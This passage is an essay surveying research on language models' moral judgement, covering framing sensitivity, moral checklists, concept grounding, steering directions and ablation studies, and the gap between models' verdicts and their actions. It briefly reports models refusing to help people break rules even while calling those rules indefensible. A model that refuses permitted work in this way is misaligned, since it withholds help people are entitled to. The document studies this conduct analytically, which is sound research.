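The way researchers ask also affects models' answers, as it did with offenders. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models' verdicts were fairly robust to superficial changes in a story but sensitive to whose point of view it took. Changing the question format reversed the most verdicts.

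The philosopher Seth Lazar has co-written both pessimistic and optimistic studies of AI models' moral competence. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested models on standard stories and on new ones that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models generally did better than non-experts on the standard stories, but several did significantly worse on the new ones.

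A year later, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases with and without distracting material. The distractions changed how many morally relevant features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

That stability is encouraging, but the test can't distinguish a model that understands a case from one that makes the same mistake every time. GPT-4o-mini's answer barely changed when a mosquito replaced the neighbour, although it should have. A convincing test needs both kinds of change, so that a model passes only if its answer changes when the harm does and stays the same when only incidental details change.

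The second optimistic study, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), tested which moral considerations models can identify. Philosophers had written checklists of the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and earlier researchers had found that models' answers missed many of them. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists too. The checklists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, whereas the models' ordinary answers had scored about 70%. The models could evidently identify considerations that they didn't mention unprompted, which resembles the finding that people with more psychopathic traits take another person's perspective better when asked to.

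Covering the points on a checklist is weak evidence of judgement, though. Llama 3.2 3B, the model that the picnic stories confused, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points. A long list will also include many of the points simply because it is long. Knowing what people consider relevant to a dilemma is closer to correct use than to giving those considerations their proper weight.

### What models can learn from text

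Language models are trained on far more text than the learner with the Chinese dictionary in Harnad's example has, and how people use words carries a lot of information about the world. For example, people write that orange is between red and yellow, and that Lyon is a short train ride from Paris.

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-trained models represent colour words with a chart of how similar the colours look to people. The two arrangements partly matched, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of Llama 2 models. They used a simple formula fitted to the real coordinates of other places, so part of the link between the models' states and the map came from the researchers. But a simple formula could work for new places only if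 the models had already arranged them roughly as they lie on the globe.

Models seem to learn some features of concepts from text better than others. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models came closest to people on features that don't depend on the senses or the body, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. They did less well on sensory features and worst on movement-related ones. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features.

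For the fourth step, the order of these results matters more than the size of the gaps. If "wrong" depends mostly on words like "hurt", "afraid" and "unfair", then models learn least well from text the kinds of meaning that moral words depend on least. A robot body might help a model learn what it is like to grip a hammer, but how it would help the model understand that hitting someone is wrong is much less clear. Being able to see doesn't guarantee better judgement either. Shaw and colleagues also showed two small models unpleasant pictures, such as pictures of rubbish, and these generally made the models less likely to choose the right action, though they had a weaker effect than the stories.

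These experiments concern structure, and philosophers disagree about whether structure is enough for words to refer to things. On one view, a model might know that "red" is closer to "orange" than to "blue" and still have nothing that connects "red" with red objects. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues instead that training on people's preferences can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, because people reward answers that are true of it. On this account, access to images or having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

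Schröder and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that a model trained on text can be expected to generalise to similar strings of words, but not to similar meanings. Their mosquito example supports this for GPT-4o-mini, but the general claim is doubtful because Llama 3.1 70B, also trained on text, responded more to the changes in meaning. The right test is how much this improves in stronger models, which a philosophical argument can't settle in advance.

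Language models also learn moral categories from text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the models separate concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty in ways that fit human judgements, and that this structure is already present after the initial training on text. This is evidence against a strong version of Schmidtke and Coelho's claim that machines need an image-like meaning behind moral words. The finding is about the models' moral concepts and leaves open whether they give any weight to care when they act.

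### Changing a model from the inside

A model's answers alone can't show whether it uses an idea or only talks about it. But researchers can also change the model's internal states and see what happens to its answers, which nobody can do as precisely with a person.

Yu and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as it read stories about moral violations of one kind, such as cruelty, and stories about conventional violations.
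2. They subtracted the average state for the conventional stories from the average state for the moral ones. The result is a direction that represents the difference between the two.
3. While the model was answering a question, they added a multiple of such a direction to its internal state:

new state = old state + strength × direction

Adding the direction shifted the model's moral answers in a predictable way, so those answers depend on the direction.

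In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for a separate moral faculty in 14 smaller models. They used 227 pairs of short phrases, with one phrase in each pair better than the other. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs concern etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence, taste, evidence or good and bad luck. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study checked which kind of standard each pair involved.

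Liga and colleagues found the ten attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, that most affected each model's moral answers. They then copied each head's output from the better version of a pair to the worse one and measured how far the answer moved. This tested whether the heads were specifically moral, in which case they should have mattered more for mocking a child than for snubbing a host. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share of the effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (ratio 0.90).

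But on 400 everyday scenarios from another test, removing the heads reduced the difference between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%. Removing ten heads at random reduced it by only 1% to 3%.

This is close to Sackris's view that moral judgement in people comes from general processes. But the models could tell the standards apart. After seeing five examples, they picked the same standard as the human annotators for 81% to 92% of the phrases, where guessing among the five would give 20%. Using general processes is therefore compatible with having a distinct moral concept, as the comparison with odd and prime numbers suggested. The moral category also seems to play a small part in the models' judgements. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging the internal direction linked to moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral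 pair by 2% to 11%, and affected the other pairs less or not at all.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also reports that models represent different kinds of wrongs as partly related. The directions for six moral concerns had an average similarity of 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

These experiments come closer than any questionnaire to showing that models have moral concepts, but they don't test whether a model's judgments depend on authority. A model can classify snubbing a host as a matter of etiquette and still judge it wrong when the host has allowed it. Researchers could combine the two methods by giving models the velp stories and checking whether the direction for harm still affects the verdict when the teacher has allowed eating.

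None of this is evidence of feeling, because a representation of harm could affect every moral answer a language model gives without the model feeling anything. A chess program may contain a number that represents the danger to its king, and it will defend more if someone raises that number, but nobody concludes that it is afraid. A language model needs some representation of harm just to predict what people write about injuries, since a story about a broken leg continues differently from one about a new hat.

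Models' reports about their own feelings are not much help either. According to Harvard's Ash Center, four leading models said they felt conflicted about difficult ethical dilemmas, then made sweeping, decisive choices. People write that they feel torn in such situations, so we would expect a model trained on their writing to say the same whether or not it felt anything. For the same reason, the interpretability results can't show that models have no feelings. Those results are evidence about the concept and about how much weight harm has in a verdict, but not about affective grounding.

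### What models say and what they do

A con artist can give excellent moral advice without following it. To learn whether a model's moral judgements guide its behaviour, researchers therefore have to compare its judgement of an act with its response when someone asks for help with that act.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tests AI models with taboo acts that harm nobody, like those in Haidt's study in Brazil and the United States. In the first part, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged the acts much as people do, though a little more leniently. They rated an act as more wrong the more it would bother someone, but their ratings did not follow how much harm they thought it did. In the second part, GPT-5 acted as an agent that could carry out requests. It consistently condemned the acts but then frequently helped with them. In a control case where the user openly meant harm, it always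 refused.

The first part matters for the second step of the four-step argument. Nichols and others treat the link between being upset and condemning harmless acts as a sign that emotion drives moral judgement. Models reproduce that link after learning from text, and nobody has shown that they are ever upset. The link may come from the emotions of the people who wrote the text, but finding it in someone's answers doesn't prove that they have the emotion themselves.

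The second part has a more ordinary explanation than knowing without caring, though it looks like a textbook case. Helping with a harmless act that one finds distasteful is often just good manners, and many people would think worse of an assistant that refused. Someone who disapproves of gambling, for example, may still give a stranger directions to a casino. GPT-5 helped with the harmless acts and refused the harmful one, so its behaviour followed harm more closely than its ratings did. The gap between its ratings and its behaviour would have been smaller if the ratings had followed harm too.

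In the study above, models helped with acts they condemned. Pattison and Manuali found the opposite. The models they tested often discussed why a rule was indefensible but still refused to help anyone break it. Both results make sense if companies train models separately on what to say about an act and on which requests to accept. People can also act against their own judgement, but they usually haven't been taught judgement and conduct separately.

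The evidence on motive is thin so far, and asking a model about its intentions adds little. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions about someone who sees wrongdoing: whether it is right to report it, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. But the model's answer to the third question is only a statement about what it would do. A more revealing experiment would give a model a long practical task that it could finish sooner by hurting someone, without mentioning ethics or asking for a verdict. Researchers could then change one word to remove the harm. If, across many unfamiliar tasks, the model took the slower route only when the shortcut would hurt someone, harm would be guiding its conduct, whether or not anything in it resembled sympathy.
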